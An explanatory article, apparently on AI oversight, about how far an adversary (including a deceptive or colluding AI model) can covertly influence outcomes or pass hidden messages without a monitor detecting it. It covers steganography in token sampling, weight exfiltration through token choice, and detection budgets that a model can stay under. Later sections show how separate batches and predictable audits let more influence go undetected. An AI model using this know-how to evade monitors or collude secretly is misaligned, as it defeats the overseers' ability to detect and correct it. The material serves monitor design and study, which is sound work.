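# How much an adversary can influence an AI model without being detected

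## Adversaries, monitors and hidden channels

Covert influence on an AI model is any change an *adversary* can cause through the model while everything still looks normal. The adversary may be an outsider, the model itself or several models working together. The *monitor* is the person or program that looks for signs of this influence, such as a reviewer who reads transcripts or a second model that scores them. The *record* is everything the monitor can see, such as text, the probabilities behind each word, timings and actions. Having to look normal limits what the adversary can do, and information theory, the mathematics of communication, can often measure how much influence is still possible. Many of the results come from computer security and cryptography, where people studied the same problem for decades before language models existed.

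### A bill and a prison

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to let a program work on confidential data without letting it pass the data on. Suppose a customer runs a service that someone else wrote, and the operating system blocks the service from files it shouldn't access. The service still has to send its owner a bill, and the amount can carry a message. If the price list allows any charge from $10.00 to $10.99, the service can use the hundred possible amounts to tell its owner which of a hundred income brackets the customer falls into, while the customer sees only a plausible charge. Lampson estimated that strict rules on the form of bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much more.

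Lampson listed other such paths. A service can signal a yes or a no to a second program by opening or closing a file, which the second program then finds locked or free. It can also vary how heavily it computes, and another program on the same machine can measure the slowdown. Other activity on the machine disturbs that signal, but as long as the service has any effect on the other program's speed, suitable coding gets the data through, though perhaps very slowly. Lampson used the term *covert channel* only for paths like this one, which nobody designed to carry information. Later authors often use it for any hidden path, including the bill.

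Lampson's full remedy was to let the customer decide what goes into every such channel. The customer computes the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept the job or refuse it. For the slowdown channel, the operating system would have to hold the program to a pace that the customer sets, which may take a lot of resources. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson therefore allowed the channel to stay open with a limit on how much information it can carry.

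With AI systems, bounding the amount of information that leaks may be the only option. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a version of the problem in which a billing program is so complicated that the customer can't inspect it or recompute its result, and can check only that the bill is roughly plausible. The only guarantee left to the customer is that the leak can't exceed the capacity of the channel times the number of messages. Overseers of a language model are in much the same position, because nobody has a complete specification of what a trained model should output.

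In 1984, Gustavus Simmons added a warden who watches the communication. In his scenario, two accomplices in widely separated cells may write to each other, but the warden's agents carry the letters and the warden reads every one. The warden allows this in the hope of deceiving one of the prisoners with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners accept because they need to plan an escape, so they must hide the plan in letters that seem harmless and have a way to tell real letters from forgeries. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives the version now standard in the field, in which the warden stops the exchange and punishes both prisoners at the first sign of anything odd. The prisoners are therefore limited by the need to avoid any suspicion, whereas Lampson's customer worries about how much information gets out.

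### Who acts, and what counts as success

A bank might use one model to screen loan applications and another to set interest rates. An outsider could influence the screening model by planting phrases in an application that raise its chance of approval, tampering with the training data, or breaking into the server that runs the model. The screening model can also be the adversary, if its training has left it with a tendency to favor some applicants and to hide this. This case resembles Lampson's service, except that the company that trained the model need not be dishonest and may know no more about the tendency than the bank does.

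Models acting together are like Simmons's prisoners, who hide messages in letters that their warden reads. The screening model might use the wording of a routine note to pass the pricing model information about which applicants are desperate for money. According to *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), agents that use tools can hide information in an open-ended range of messages, timings and tool actions, which a capable model can change as it goes along. A monitor who reads only the notes may therefore miss signals elsewhere in the record.

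In these cases, success can mean shifting an outcome or sending a message. If the screening model approves 52 of every 100 applicants where an honest one would approve 50, it has shifted an outcome without sending a message. Its *influence* is the size of that shift, two percentage points in the expected approval rate. If the model instead marks whether each applicant is desperate by choosing between two ordinary phrases, it sends one bit per application (the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question), and its approval rate need not change.

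Lampson noted that a service that does its job badly leaves the customer with evidence, in the form of wrong outputs, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. This difference is smaller for a model whose outputs vary by chance, because two extra approvals in a hundred could be chance and the evidence appears only over many cases. Even a very few well-chosen bits can trigger a very harmful action, a problem Schroeder de Witt calls *strategic confinement*.

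### Coins and noisy lines

Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measured how uncertain an outcome is before it happens and named the measure *entropy*. For a coin that lands heads with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because its tosses are easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has zero. Entropies of independent tosses add up, so a thousand tosses of the nine-in-ten coin have about 469 bits, and a good code needs about that many binary digits to record the results. Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

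Suppose a line carries a thousand yes/no symbols a second, yes and no equally often, and noise flips one symbol in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits a second. This is the thousand bits sent minus the uncertainty about them that remains after reception, which is H(0.01), or 0.081 bits per symbol. Shannon rejected the simpler method of subtracting only the ten wrong symbols, which gives 990 bits a second, because the receiver does not know which ten are wrong. If noise flipped half the symbols, that method would give 500 bits a second, although the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. The remaining uncertainty would then be a full bit per symbol, so the line would transmit no information.

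The quantity that remains after this deduction now goes by the name of *mutual information*. For a sent symbol X and a received symbol Y,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X once Y is known. Mutual information is zero when the two have nothing to do with each other, and it comes out the same if X and Y trade places.

The rate at which a line carries information depends on how the sender uses it as well as on the noise. *Channel capacity* is the mutual information at the sender's best mix of symbols, which is 919 bits a second for this line with its one error in a hundred. Shannon proved that coding can make errors as rare as anyone likes at every rate below capacity, and that no code can do this above it. Now suppose that nine in ten symbols in the line's ordinary traffic are yes, and that any other mix would attract attention. In this simplest case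 of avoiding detection, the sender has to match that mix, which reduces the rate to about 413 bits a second.

The formula also supports Lampson's remark about faint signals. A line that gets 49 symbols in 100 wrong is barely distinguishable from coin tossing, and its capacity is about 0.0003 bits per symbol. At a thousand symbols a second, it can still carry about 25,000 bits, or three kilobytes, a day, which is more than enough for a password.

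Written language leaves a good deal of room for hidden messages, which have to be encoded in the choices a writer is free to make. Shannon estimated that the structure of English, counting patterns up to about eight letters long, determines roughly half of what a person writes and leaves the writer free to choose the other half.

### How a language model picks the next word

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model first assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far. A separate and much simpler program, the sampler, then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. For questions about hidden messages, it is better to treat the model and the sampler separately, since different people may control them. Some papers combine them. *Heads or Tails* (2025),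 for example, defines a language model as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens. The model gives them raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Numbers that select it |
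|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 0.637 | 0 to 0.637 |
| escalate the case | 0.202 | 0.637 to 0.839 |
| ask for clarification | 0.142 | 0.839 to 0.981 |
| deny the request | 0.019 | 0.981 to 1 |

The sampler takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator, a program whose output looks random, and picks the token whose interval contains that number. A draw of 0.70 escalates the case. The same probabilities and the same number always produce the same token. Operators can adjust the role of chance with a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Halving the normal temperature raises the first token's share to 87 percent, and doubling it lowers the share to 45 percent. Under greedy decoding, the program skips the draw and always picks the most likely token.

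Whoever controls the random draw can use it to send messages. For example, a sender could encode a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, by picking a number from the lower half of the range for 0 and from the upper half for 1. A receiver who can compute the same table and sees that the case was escalated knows the bit was 1, because the whole interval for escalation lies in the upper half. If the receiver sees a lookup instead, the bit could be either, but it is 0 with a probability of 78 percent. The mutual information between the secret bit and the token is about 0.52 bits. Better schemes can convey more, but none can exceed 1.39 bits, the entropy of the four probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the sampler has no choice of token and so cannot send messages this way.

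In ordinary use, the operator's random number generator picks each token according to the model's probabilities, so a model can hide a message of its own only in those probabilities. An intruder who controls the server can choose the tokens directly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who leaves the model unchanged but uses this control to smuggle out its weights (the numbers that make it up) through the choice of tokens in everyday answers. A monitor who knows the generator's starting value, or *seed*, can repeat the draw and look for tokens that should not have come up. The check is imperfect because small numerical differences between runs often prevent even an uncompromised server from reproducing its own output exactly.

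### Hiding the content, hiding the message, marking the text

Encryption would not help the prisoners, because a warden who sees an encrypted message will stop it without needing to decrypt it. Encryption provides *secrecy*, which hides what a message says, while *steganography* hides the fact that there is a message at all. Shannon made this distinction in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) but set concealment aside as "primarily a psychological problem". That description fits invisible ink, whose success depends on what a guard thinks to look for, but it fits text drawn from a language model much less well, because the sender can compute the probability of every word.

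Yan and colleagues describe a steganographic system as having a procedure for embedding a message in ordinary-looking material, a procedure for extracting it, and usually a *shared key*, which is secret randomness known to the sender and receiver but not the monitor. A common and prudent assumption is that the monitor knows both procedures and lacks only the key.

*Watermarking* uses tools similar to those of steganography, but for a different purpose. A watermark is a mark in a text, image or recording that shows where it came from, and its presence may be public. Film distributors use watermarks to trace pirated copies, and audience researchers use them to count radio and television listeners. In *Information Forensics and Security*, Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) write that the two differ mainly in what counts as failure. Steganography fails once someone detects its use, even if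 nobody can read the message. A watermark usually has to survive cropping, compression and deliberate attempts to remove it, but it can carry very little information and still work. Rinberg and colleagues place the two on a spectrum, because a watermark often carries only one bit, its presence or absence, and a sender who repeats the technique many times can send longer messages.

### What the monitor has to go on

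The warden can act on a letter without decoding it, by knowing how innocent prisoners write and noticing that these two write differently. Similarly, a monitor compares the record with the *baseline distribution*, which is how the record varies when no adversary is at work. Total variation distance and relative entropy both measure how much two distributions differ. Barni and colleagues call a hidden channel perfectly secure when its output follows the baseline exactly, and point out that the sender can achieve this only by knowing the baseline.

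The monitor may not have a baseline to compare the model's output against. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that nobody can say what a model's written reasoning would look like with nothing hidden in it. Where a baseline does exist, an adversary who departs from it can do more but is easier to catch. What is the most an adversary can do without being detected, given a particular monitor and record?

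## What it means for a monitor to be unable to tell

### Two explanations and two errors

A monitor must decide whether a record came from the baseline distribution P or, because an adversary was at work, from some other distribution Q. It raises a *false alarm* if it flags a record from P, and it commits a *miss* if it passes a record from Q. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as monitors, scores them on both error rates. Neither rate means much alone, because a monitor can avoid all misses by flagging every record, or all false alarms by flagging none.

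The bank's screening model approves 52 of every 100 applicants, where an honest model would approve 50. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the monitor sees only approvals and refusals, and that each decision is independent of the others. An approval is then 0.52/0.50 = 1.04 times as likely with the adversary as without, and a refusal is 0.48/0.50 = 0.96 times as likely. Multiplying these factors over the whole record gives the *likelihood ratio*, Q(record)/P(record). For 25 decisions with 13 approvals, the ratio is 1.04¹³ × 0.96¹², or about 1.02, so the record is very slightly more likely with the adversary than without. With 12 approvals, the ratio is 0.94.

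The *likelihood-ratio test* flags a record if this ratio exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the monitor flags every batch of 25 with at least 13 approvals, which includes half of the honest batches and 58 percent of the tilted ones. With a higher threshold that requires at least 17 approvals, it flags 5 percent of honest batches and 8 percent of tilted ones.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that no test catches more at a given false-alarm rate than one that flags the records with the highest ratio of Q to P. Flagging a record adds P(record) to the false-alarm rate and Q(record) to the catch rate. A monitor with a limit on its false-alarm rate therefore catches the most by flagging records in descending order of that ratio until it reaches the limit. Any other test with the same false-alarm rate replaces some of those records with others that add just as much to the false-alarm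 rate but less to the catch rate.

### The best possible score

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares: the altered records that the monitor flags and the clean records that it passes. Guessing scores 50 percent. If F is the set of records that the monitor flags, then

balanced accuracy = ½ [Q(F) + 1 − P(F)] = ½ + ½ [Q(F) − P(F)].

Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest value that Q(F) − P(F) can take for any set F. No monitor can therefore score more than

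½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

The likelihood-ratio test with a threshold of 1 reaches this limit, since it flags exactly the records more likely under Q than under P. For the batches of 25 decisions, TV is 0.08 and the best score is 54 percent. Yu, Wei and Luo (2020), in *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels*, state the equivalent result that the best test's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to 1 − TV.

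If TV is zero, P and Q are the same distribution, so every test flags altered records exactly as often as clean ones and the adversary is statistically undetectable. An adversary who can't achieve this can still try to keep TV small. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's catch rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε, which means TV is at most ε. This limit applies to every monitor, and one with limited computing power may do much worse.

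### Counting evidence in nats

Total variation is awkward for long records because it doesn't add up. P and Q differ by 0.02 on a single loan decision and by 0.08 on 25 of them, whereas 25 times 0.02 would be 0.5. Relative entropy is easier to work with:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)].

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio, averaged over the records that the adversary produces, measures how much evidence of tampering an altered record contains on average. For one loan decision, this average is 0.52 ln 1.04 + 0.48 ln 0.96, or about 0.0008 nats.

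The likelihood ratios of independent steps multiply, so their logarithms add, and n steps contain n times as much evidence as one. Twenty-five decisions contain 0.02 nats. When steps depend on each other, as words in a text do, the total is still a sum, but each step's term compares its distributions under P and Q given all the earlier steps. An adversary can therefore look normal at each step taken alone and still be easy to detect. If the screening model alternated between approving and refusing applicants, its approval rate would be exactly 50 percent, but every decision after the first would add 0.69 nats.

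Two inequalities convert relative entropy into a limit on total variation. Pinsker's inequality is

TV ≤ √(D/2).

With D = 0.02 nats it gives TV ≤ 0.1, so no monitor of any kind can exceed a balanced accuracy of 55 percent. The true limit for the 25 decisions is 54 percent, so little is lost. But Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, calls the inequality "totally and utterly useless" above 2 nats, where it says only that TV is below some number greater than 1, which is always true. Canonne recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound instead:

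TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)).

This one stays below 1 for every finite D. For small D it is looser than Pinsker's inequality by a factor of about √2, and it becomes the tighter of the two at about 1.6 nats. For the screening model, the highest balanced accuracy that each inequality permits compares with the true best as follows:

| Decisions | Total D (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | True best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
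| 25 | 0.02 | 55.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 81.6% | 87.1% | 73.6% |
| 2,500 | 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 84.1% |
| 10,000 | 8 | no limit | 99.99% | 97.7% |

Pinsker's inequality is more useful to an adversary planning to stay hidden, because it justifies a larger budget. It allows 0.02 nats if TV must stay at or below 0.1, while the condition that Khazraei and colleagues derive from the Bretagnolle–Huber bound allows only 0.01. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is more useful for working out how long a monitor must watch to be nearly certain. It shows that the bank's monitor needs at least 4,000 decisions for a balanced accuracy of 99 percent and at least 6,900 for 99.9 percent, whereas Pinsker's inequality can never show that it needs more than 2,500.

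### A budget for the whole record or for each step

If the evidence grows with every step, a patient monitor should win eventually, and Stein's lemma describes how fast. Suppose the monitor keeps its false-alarm rate below some fixed level. As TU Berlin's *Applications to Error Probability Analysis* explains, the lowest miss rate it can achieve then shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, roughly as

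e^(−n D(P‖Q)),

where D(P‖Q) is the relative entropy per step with the two distributions swapped. For the screening model this is also 0.0008 nats, so in the long run the miss rate falls by a factor of ten for about every 2,900 further decisions.

Because of the lemma, some researchers define stealth by how fast evidence builds up. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, require the relative entropy per step to be at most a constant in the long run. A detector that must keep its miss rate low then can't reduce its false-alarm rate faster than that constant allows. With a cap of about 0.0008 nats per step, the screening model could keep its two-point tilt forever and still count as stealthy. But the best monitor, which is barely better than guessing after 25 decisions, is right 97.7 percent of the time after 10,000.

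Khazraei and colleagues object to the per-step definition for this reason and cap the total instead, so the monitor can't get past the limit by waiting longer. The detection budget δ is a cap of this kind on D(Q‖P) over the whole record, so an adversary who stays longer must do less at each step. If δ is 0.02 nats over 10,000 decisions, the screening model's tilt can be only about a tenth of a percentage point.

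A signal that gets fainter as the record gets longer can still be detected, as Yu and colleagues showed for a radio signal hidden in noise. In their setup, the signal's power relative to the noise falls as n^(−τ), where n is the length of the transmission, and the total relative entropy is about n^(1−2τ)/4 nats. If τ is below ½, this total keeps growing with n and TV tends to 1, so the monitor can eventually detect the signal with near certainty even though each symbol gets harder to notice. If τ is above ½, TV tends to 0.

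### Which way round to measure

D(Q‖P) and D(P‖Q) are close for the screening model, but they can be very different. If an adversary makes a model produce, once in a million replies, a string that an honest model never produces, D(Q‖P) is infinite, because the string is conclusive proof whenever it appears. D(P‖Q) is only about a millionth of a nat, because an honest model's replies never contain the string, and its absence is almost no evidence. If the adversary instead suppresses a reply that an honest model gives once in a million times, the two values are swapped. In both cases, TV for a single reply is one in a million.

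Total variation is the same in either direction, so both inequalities hold for D(Q‖P) and for D(P‖Q), and a small value of either one is enough to keep the adversary hidden. Research on covert radio uses both. According to *Gaussian Signalling for Covert Communications* (Yan, Cong and colleagues, 2018), the work that established the square-root law capped D(P‖Q), and several later papers capped D(Q‖P). For bell-curve signals in bell-curve noise, D(P‖Q) is never larger than D(Q‖P), so a cap of the same number of nats is stricter on D(Q‖P) and lets less information through. A bell curve is the best signal shape under a cap on D(Q‖P), but a skewed signal can beat it under a cap on D(P‖Q). The difference between the two caps becomes negligible as the budget shrinks towards zero.

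The string that appears once in a million replies shows that a cap on relative entropy in either direction is stricter than hiding requires. Tahmasbi and Bloch (2017), in *First and Second Order Asymptotics in Covert Communication*, therefore argue for capping total variation, which directly limits how well the monitor can detect the adversary at every false-alarm rate. They also consider capping the catch rate at one particular false-alarm rate. This gives the adversary at least as much room, but only if the adversary knows the monitor's threshold. Relative entropy remains popular because it adds up over steps and is closely related to mutual information.

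### Nine models against the limit

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how close language models come to the limit of ½ + ½ TV when they monitor a single exchange. In the test, several customers share a server. A user asks for an item of their own data, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value. In a leak, that value belongs to another customer. The monitor reads the exchange and either approves or blocks it.

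Xu built the exchanges from 40 kinds of personal data, each with four interchangeable values, so that TV would be known exactly. For each exchange, the test draws two values and tosses a coin to decide which is the user's and which is the other customer's. The monitor sees one ordinary value whether or not there was a leak, so P and Q are identical and TV is zero. Xu then raised TV to a chosen value by making that share of the leaks conspicuous, using a value from the wrong kind of data, such as the blood type "O+" for a delivery address.

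At TV = 0 all nine models scored about 50 percent, the best possible score. At TV = 1 a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right kind of data scored 100 percent, while the models averaged 60.9 percent and the best reached 70. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best models of late 2026, so these averages are a poor guide to what a current model would score. More capable models did no better than weaker ones, though nine models are too few to detect a moderate effect of capability.

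Most of them needed to be told what to look for. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind, the seven models' average at TV = 1 rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. At TV = 0, they remained at chance with the same instruction, as the limit requires.

Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts. The first is ½ − ½ TV, which no monitor can recover because the record doesn't contain the information. The second comes from missing background knowledge, and the third from information that the monitor could have used but didn't. With the misplaced blood type, the models' entire 39-point shortfall was of the third kind, since anyone knows that "O+" is not an address. In a comparison test, leaks instead showed an ordinary value of the right kind that the test had secretly designated. TV was again 1, but only a monitor that knew the designated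 value could use that information, and the models scored 49.8 percent.

Recording more can expose a leak that no monitor could detect from a single exchange. Xu ran the same request a second time with the other customer's data changed, so that a changed answer would reveal the leak. Models given both answers and a rule for comparing them averaged 90 percent. With both answers but no rule, they averaged 65.8 percent. When asked to imagine the second run and apply the rule, they scored 50.4 percent. The limit still holds, but it now applies to pairs of answers, whose distribution differs when there is a leak.

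### When the monitor does not know the baseline

Researchers can easily be wrong about P and Q, even in a laboratory. In an earlier version of the test, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and two leading language models judged all 40 pairs impossible to tell apart. But the leaked value was the larger, higher-tier or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be compared this way, so a monitor could beat chance without reading the question.

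Outside the laboratory, a monitor seldom knows Q, because the adversary chooses it, and without Q it can't compute the likelihood ratio. If it doesn't know P either, it has to compare new records with a sample that it believes to be clean. The number of records this takes grows as the larger of

m^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and m^(1/2)/ε²,

where m is the number of different values a record can have and ε is the size of the difference to detect (on a scale where it equals twice the total variation distance). Leaving aside a constant factor, a difference of 0.1 in a yes/no decision takes about 140 records. A text of just two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 2.5 billion possible values, and the same difference takes about 40 million records.

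Monitors have to reduce the record to a summary, such as the approval rate, and they can't detect changes in anything the summary leaves out. Xu tested this with answers that varied in wording and could leak data in the requested value or in a passing remark. Models that compared only the requested value across two runs caught 99.7 percent of the leaks in that value but only 1.4 percent of the leaks in the remark. Models that looked for any difference caught 90.4 percent of the leaks in the remark but also flagged 75.7 percent of clean traffic.

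Another approach is to compare groups of agents. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that picks out behavior much more common in one group than in others and passes it to a person to judge. The researchers used it to discover that a programming benchmark included the correct code where agents could find it, which had inflated the scores of five models. This approach doesn't require anyone to describe the misbehavior in advance, but it can't reveal anything that all the groups do equally often.

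The supposedly clean sample may also be biased. If the screening model has favored certain applicants from the start, its past decisions have the same bias as its new ones, so comparing them won't reveal it. A small TV between P and Q guarantees that no monitor can tell them apart, but a large TV helps only a monitor that can learn what P is.

### When attacks are rare

Balanced accuracy gives clean and altered records equal weight, which is misleading if almost all records are clean. Suppose an adversary has altered 100 records out of 100,000, and a monitor catches 90 percent of altered records with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5 percent, but it raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than two alarms in a hundred are real. If the adversary keeps TV at 0.1, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate can catch at most 15 percent of the altered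 records, or 15 records among about 5,000 alarms.

At the rates of attack and failure that users might expect, most of the alarms from a detector for AI agents can be false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector that, given an attacked run and a clean run, ranks the attacked one as more suspicious 88 percent of the time. With its threshold set to catch 80 percent of attacks, it raises 12 false alarms for every real one if 2 percent of runs are attacks. If one run in a thousand is an attack, only one alarm in 250 is real. At the 2 percent rate, 11.7 percent of alarms are real if all the clean runs are ordinary, and 3.9 percent if all of them are hard to tell from attacks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports similar figures for a detector that catches 63 percent of failed runs and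 flags 10 percent of successful ones. A quarter of its flags are correct if one run in 20 fails, and 6 percent if one in 100 does. The paper recommends setting the threshold by how many alarms the staff can handle.

A monitor also needs more evidence when alteration is rare. The odds that a record is altered are the odds before anyone looked at it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If one screening model in a thousand has the two-point tilt, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the likelihood ratio has to reach 999, which is 6.9 nats of evidence, before the tilt is as likely as not. At 0.0008 nats per decision, a tilted model takes about 8,600 decisions on average to produce that much, and by then it has approved about 170 more applicants than a model without the tilt would have.

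## How far an undetected adversary can shift what the monitor records

### From detectability to influence

Total variation (TV) distance limits both what an adversary can achieve and how well a monitor can detect it. Suppose the record shows a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the bank's screening model approved a particular applicant. Because TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event, the adversary can't change the probability of approval by more than TV.

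The same argument covers amounts. If the outcome is a whole number of dollars between 0 and B, its expected value equals the chance that it is at least $1, plus the chance that it is at least $2, and so on up to B. Each of these B chances moves by at most TV, so

|E_Q(outcome) − E_P(outcome)| ≤ B · TV(P, Q),

where E_Q and E_P are the expected values with and without the adversary. At TV = 0.1, where no monitor can score above 55 percent, a model that decides how much of a $1 million fund to lend can shift the expected amount by at most $100,000. No tighter limit holds for every outcome. Katsoulakis, Rey-Bellet and Wang (2016), in *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification*, give an equivalent definition of total variation as the largest shift in any outcome, measured against the outcome's range.

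### Many small steps

This bound is far too loose over a long deployment. Suppose the screening model makes 10,000 decisions and the outcome is the number of approvals, so B is 10,000. With a budget of δ = 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality keeps TV at or below 0.1, so the bound, B · TV, allows up to 1,000 extra approvals. But a model that approved 6,000 applicants where an honest one approves 5,000 would add about 0.02 nats of divergence per decision, or 200 in total, 10,000 times the budget.

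Adding up the evidence step by step gives a much tighter limit. This requires a memoryless baseline, meaning that an honest model's behavior at each step doesn't depend on earlier steps, though the adversary's may depend on them in any way. Let each step have an outcome between 0 and 1, and let δᵢ be the relative entropy that step i adds on average, given everything before it.

1. At step i, the expected outcome shifts by at most that step's TV, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(δᵢ/2). Averaging over possible histories doesn't raise this limit, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.
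2. The total shift is therefore at most √(δ₁/2) + √(δ₂/2) + … + √(δₙ/2).
3. The δᵢ add up to at most δ, and for a fixed total this sum is largest when they are all equal to δ/n. It then comes to n · √(δ/2n), so

total shift ≤ √(nδ/2).

With δ = 0.02, the adversary can gain at most 10 step-units in 10,000 steps and 100 in a million, where a step-unit is the difference between the lowest and highest outcome of one step. The screening model can come very close to this limit. Over 10,000 decisions, it can raise its approval rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which yields ten extra approvals.

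The square root reflects the size of chance variation. The number of approvals from an honest model has a standard deviation of 50 over 10,000 decisions and 500 over a million. In both cases, the adversary can add at most a fifth of a standard deviation.

An undetected adversary can shift the record less when honest outcomes vary less. *How biased is your model?* (Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2017) uses the baseline variance, which gives a limit of about √(2nvδ) for small budgets, where v is the variance of one step's outcome. An evenly balanced yes/no decision has v = 1/4, which gives the earlier limit of √(nδ/2). If an honest model produces the outcome only once in a hundred steps, v is about 0.01 and the limit over 10,000 steps falls from ten to two.

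### What the square root depends on

A monitor can limit how far an adversary shifts an outcome only if the record contains that outcome. For example, a monitor who sees only approvals and refusals can limit how many extra loans the model approves, but not how many of the borrowers default. The model can keep its approval rate at 50 percent while approving the half of applicants who are more likely to default.

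The outcome also has to be a sum of separate amounts. Suppose the bank will expand its lending if the model approves more than half of 10,000 applicants. Ten extra approvals raise the chance of expansion from 50 to about 58 percent. If the expansion is worth $100 million, the adversary shifts the expected value by about $8 million. Only the first bound, B · TV, applies here.

Memory in the baseline can greatly weaken the limit. In the extreme case, an honest model tosses one coin at the start and then makes the same decision 10,000 times. An adversary can bias that toss from 50 to 60 percent using 0.02 nats and gain 1,000 approvals on average. For milder memory, Katsoulakis and colleagues replace the variance v with a sum that also includes the correlations between each step and all the others. If an honest model approves half of all applicants but repeats its previous decision 19 times in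 20, the limit over 10,000 decisions rises from 10 approvals to about 44. *Uncertainty Quantification for Markov Processes via Variational Principles and Functional Inequalities* (Birrell and Rey-Bellet, 2018) derives similar bounds that hold even when the adversary has a longer memory than the baseline.

The budget of 0.02 nats has to cover the whole record. If a monitor reviews a million decisions in 100 separate batches and keeps no evidence from one batch to the next, the adversary can use 0.02 nats in every batch. It then gains 10 step-units per batch, or 1,000 in all, whereas a single continuous record would have limited it to 100. The batches together contain 2 nats of evidence, but the monitor never combines them.

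All these limits apply to the change from the baseline, which may itself be bad. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of models trained against automatic checkers, notes that relative entropy from a reference model limits how much a model's chance of exploiting checker errors can change. That chance is therefore sure to be small only if it was also small in the reference model.

A shift of s step-units leaves at least 2s²/n nats of evidence in the record, but a monitor that uses the evidence badly may miss even a large shift. Against such a monitor, the adversary's real budget is larger than 0.02 nats.

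### Blatant acts and random audits

Some acts are conclusive evidence as soon as anyone examines them, such as a transfer of the bank's money to a stranger. Suppose the bank checks 1 percent of the model's acts at random and every check of a blatant act exposes it. The chance of escaping after k such acts is

0.99ᵏ,

which falls to half after about 69 acts and to 1 percent after 459. The length of the deployment doesn't appear in the formula. An adversary with a million opportunities gets no more blatant acts than one with 10,000.

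The table compares this with small shifts under a budget of 0.02 nats:

| Steps | Small shifts, one continuous record | Small shifts, separate batches of 10,000 | Blatant acts before the chance of escape falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 69 |
| 1 million | 100 | 1,000 | 69 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100,000 | 69 |

The risks in the table differ. An adversary that stops at 69 blatant acts has a 50 percent chance of being exposed. To keep that chance to 10 percent, it has to stop at ten acts. Those ten acts match the ten step-units that small shifts yield over 10,000 steps, but over a million steps small shifts yield ten times as much.

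The audit figure depends on how good the checks are. If a check catches only half of the blatant acts it examines, the adversary can commit about 138 before its chance of escaping detection falls to half. If the adversary can predict which acts the bank will check, there is no limit. Audits also help against small shifts when a reviewer can tell that an individual decision was wrong. The square-root bound matters most when each decision looks defensible and only the pattern is suspicious.

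A developer who deploys a model without trusting it can convert both figures into dollar losses. Suppose no single decision can cost more than $1,000. The expected loss from small shifts is then at most $10,000 over 10,000 decisions and $100,000 over a million decisions, which together put $1 billion at stake. Sixty-nine blatant acts cost at most $69,000. The developer can halve both totals by halving the largest possible loss from one act, for example with a lower limit on loans. The average harm per decision from small shifts also falls as the deployment gets longer, as long as someone keeps a continuous record.

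Neither figure is very reassuring if a single act can be ruinous, because the audit misses the first blatant act 99 times in 100. Both figures also apply only to an adversary that needs to stay hidden. A model with nothing to lose from exposure, perhaps because its deployment is about to end, can ignore the budget.

### An attack on a control system

Control engineers worked out the same trade-off for machinery. Bai and colleagues consider a physical system whose state at each step depends on its previous state, a command from a controller and random noise. The controller receives only noisy measurements, so it estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement from earlier measurements and commands, then uses the prediction error to correct the estimate. Without an attack, the errors are independent draws from a bell curve of known variance, which gives the monitor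 an exact baseline.

The attacker replaces the commands on their way to the plant. It knows how the plant works and which command the controller sent, but it can't predict the noise. The filter's estimates become less accurate because they are still based on the original commands. The attacker wants to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, while the controller may run any test on the measurements.

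An attack is *ε-stealthy* under the per-step definition if, in the long run, a detector that keeps its miss rate low can't make its false-alarm rate after k steps shrink faster than

e^(−εk).

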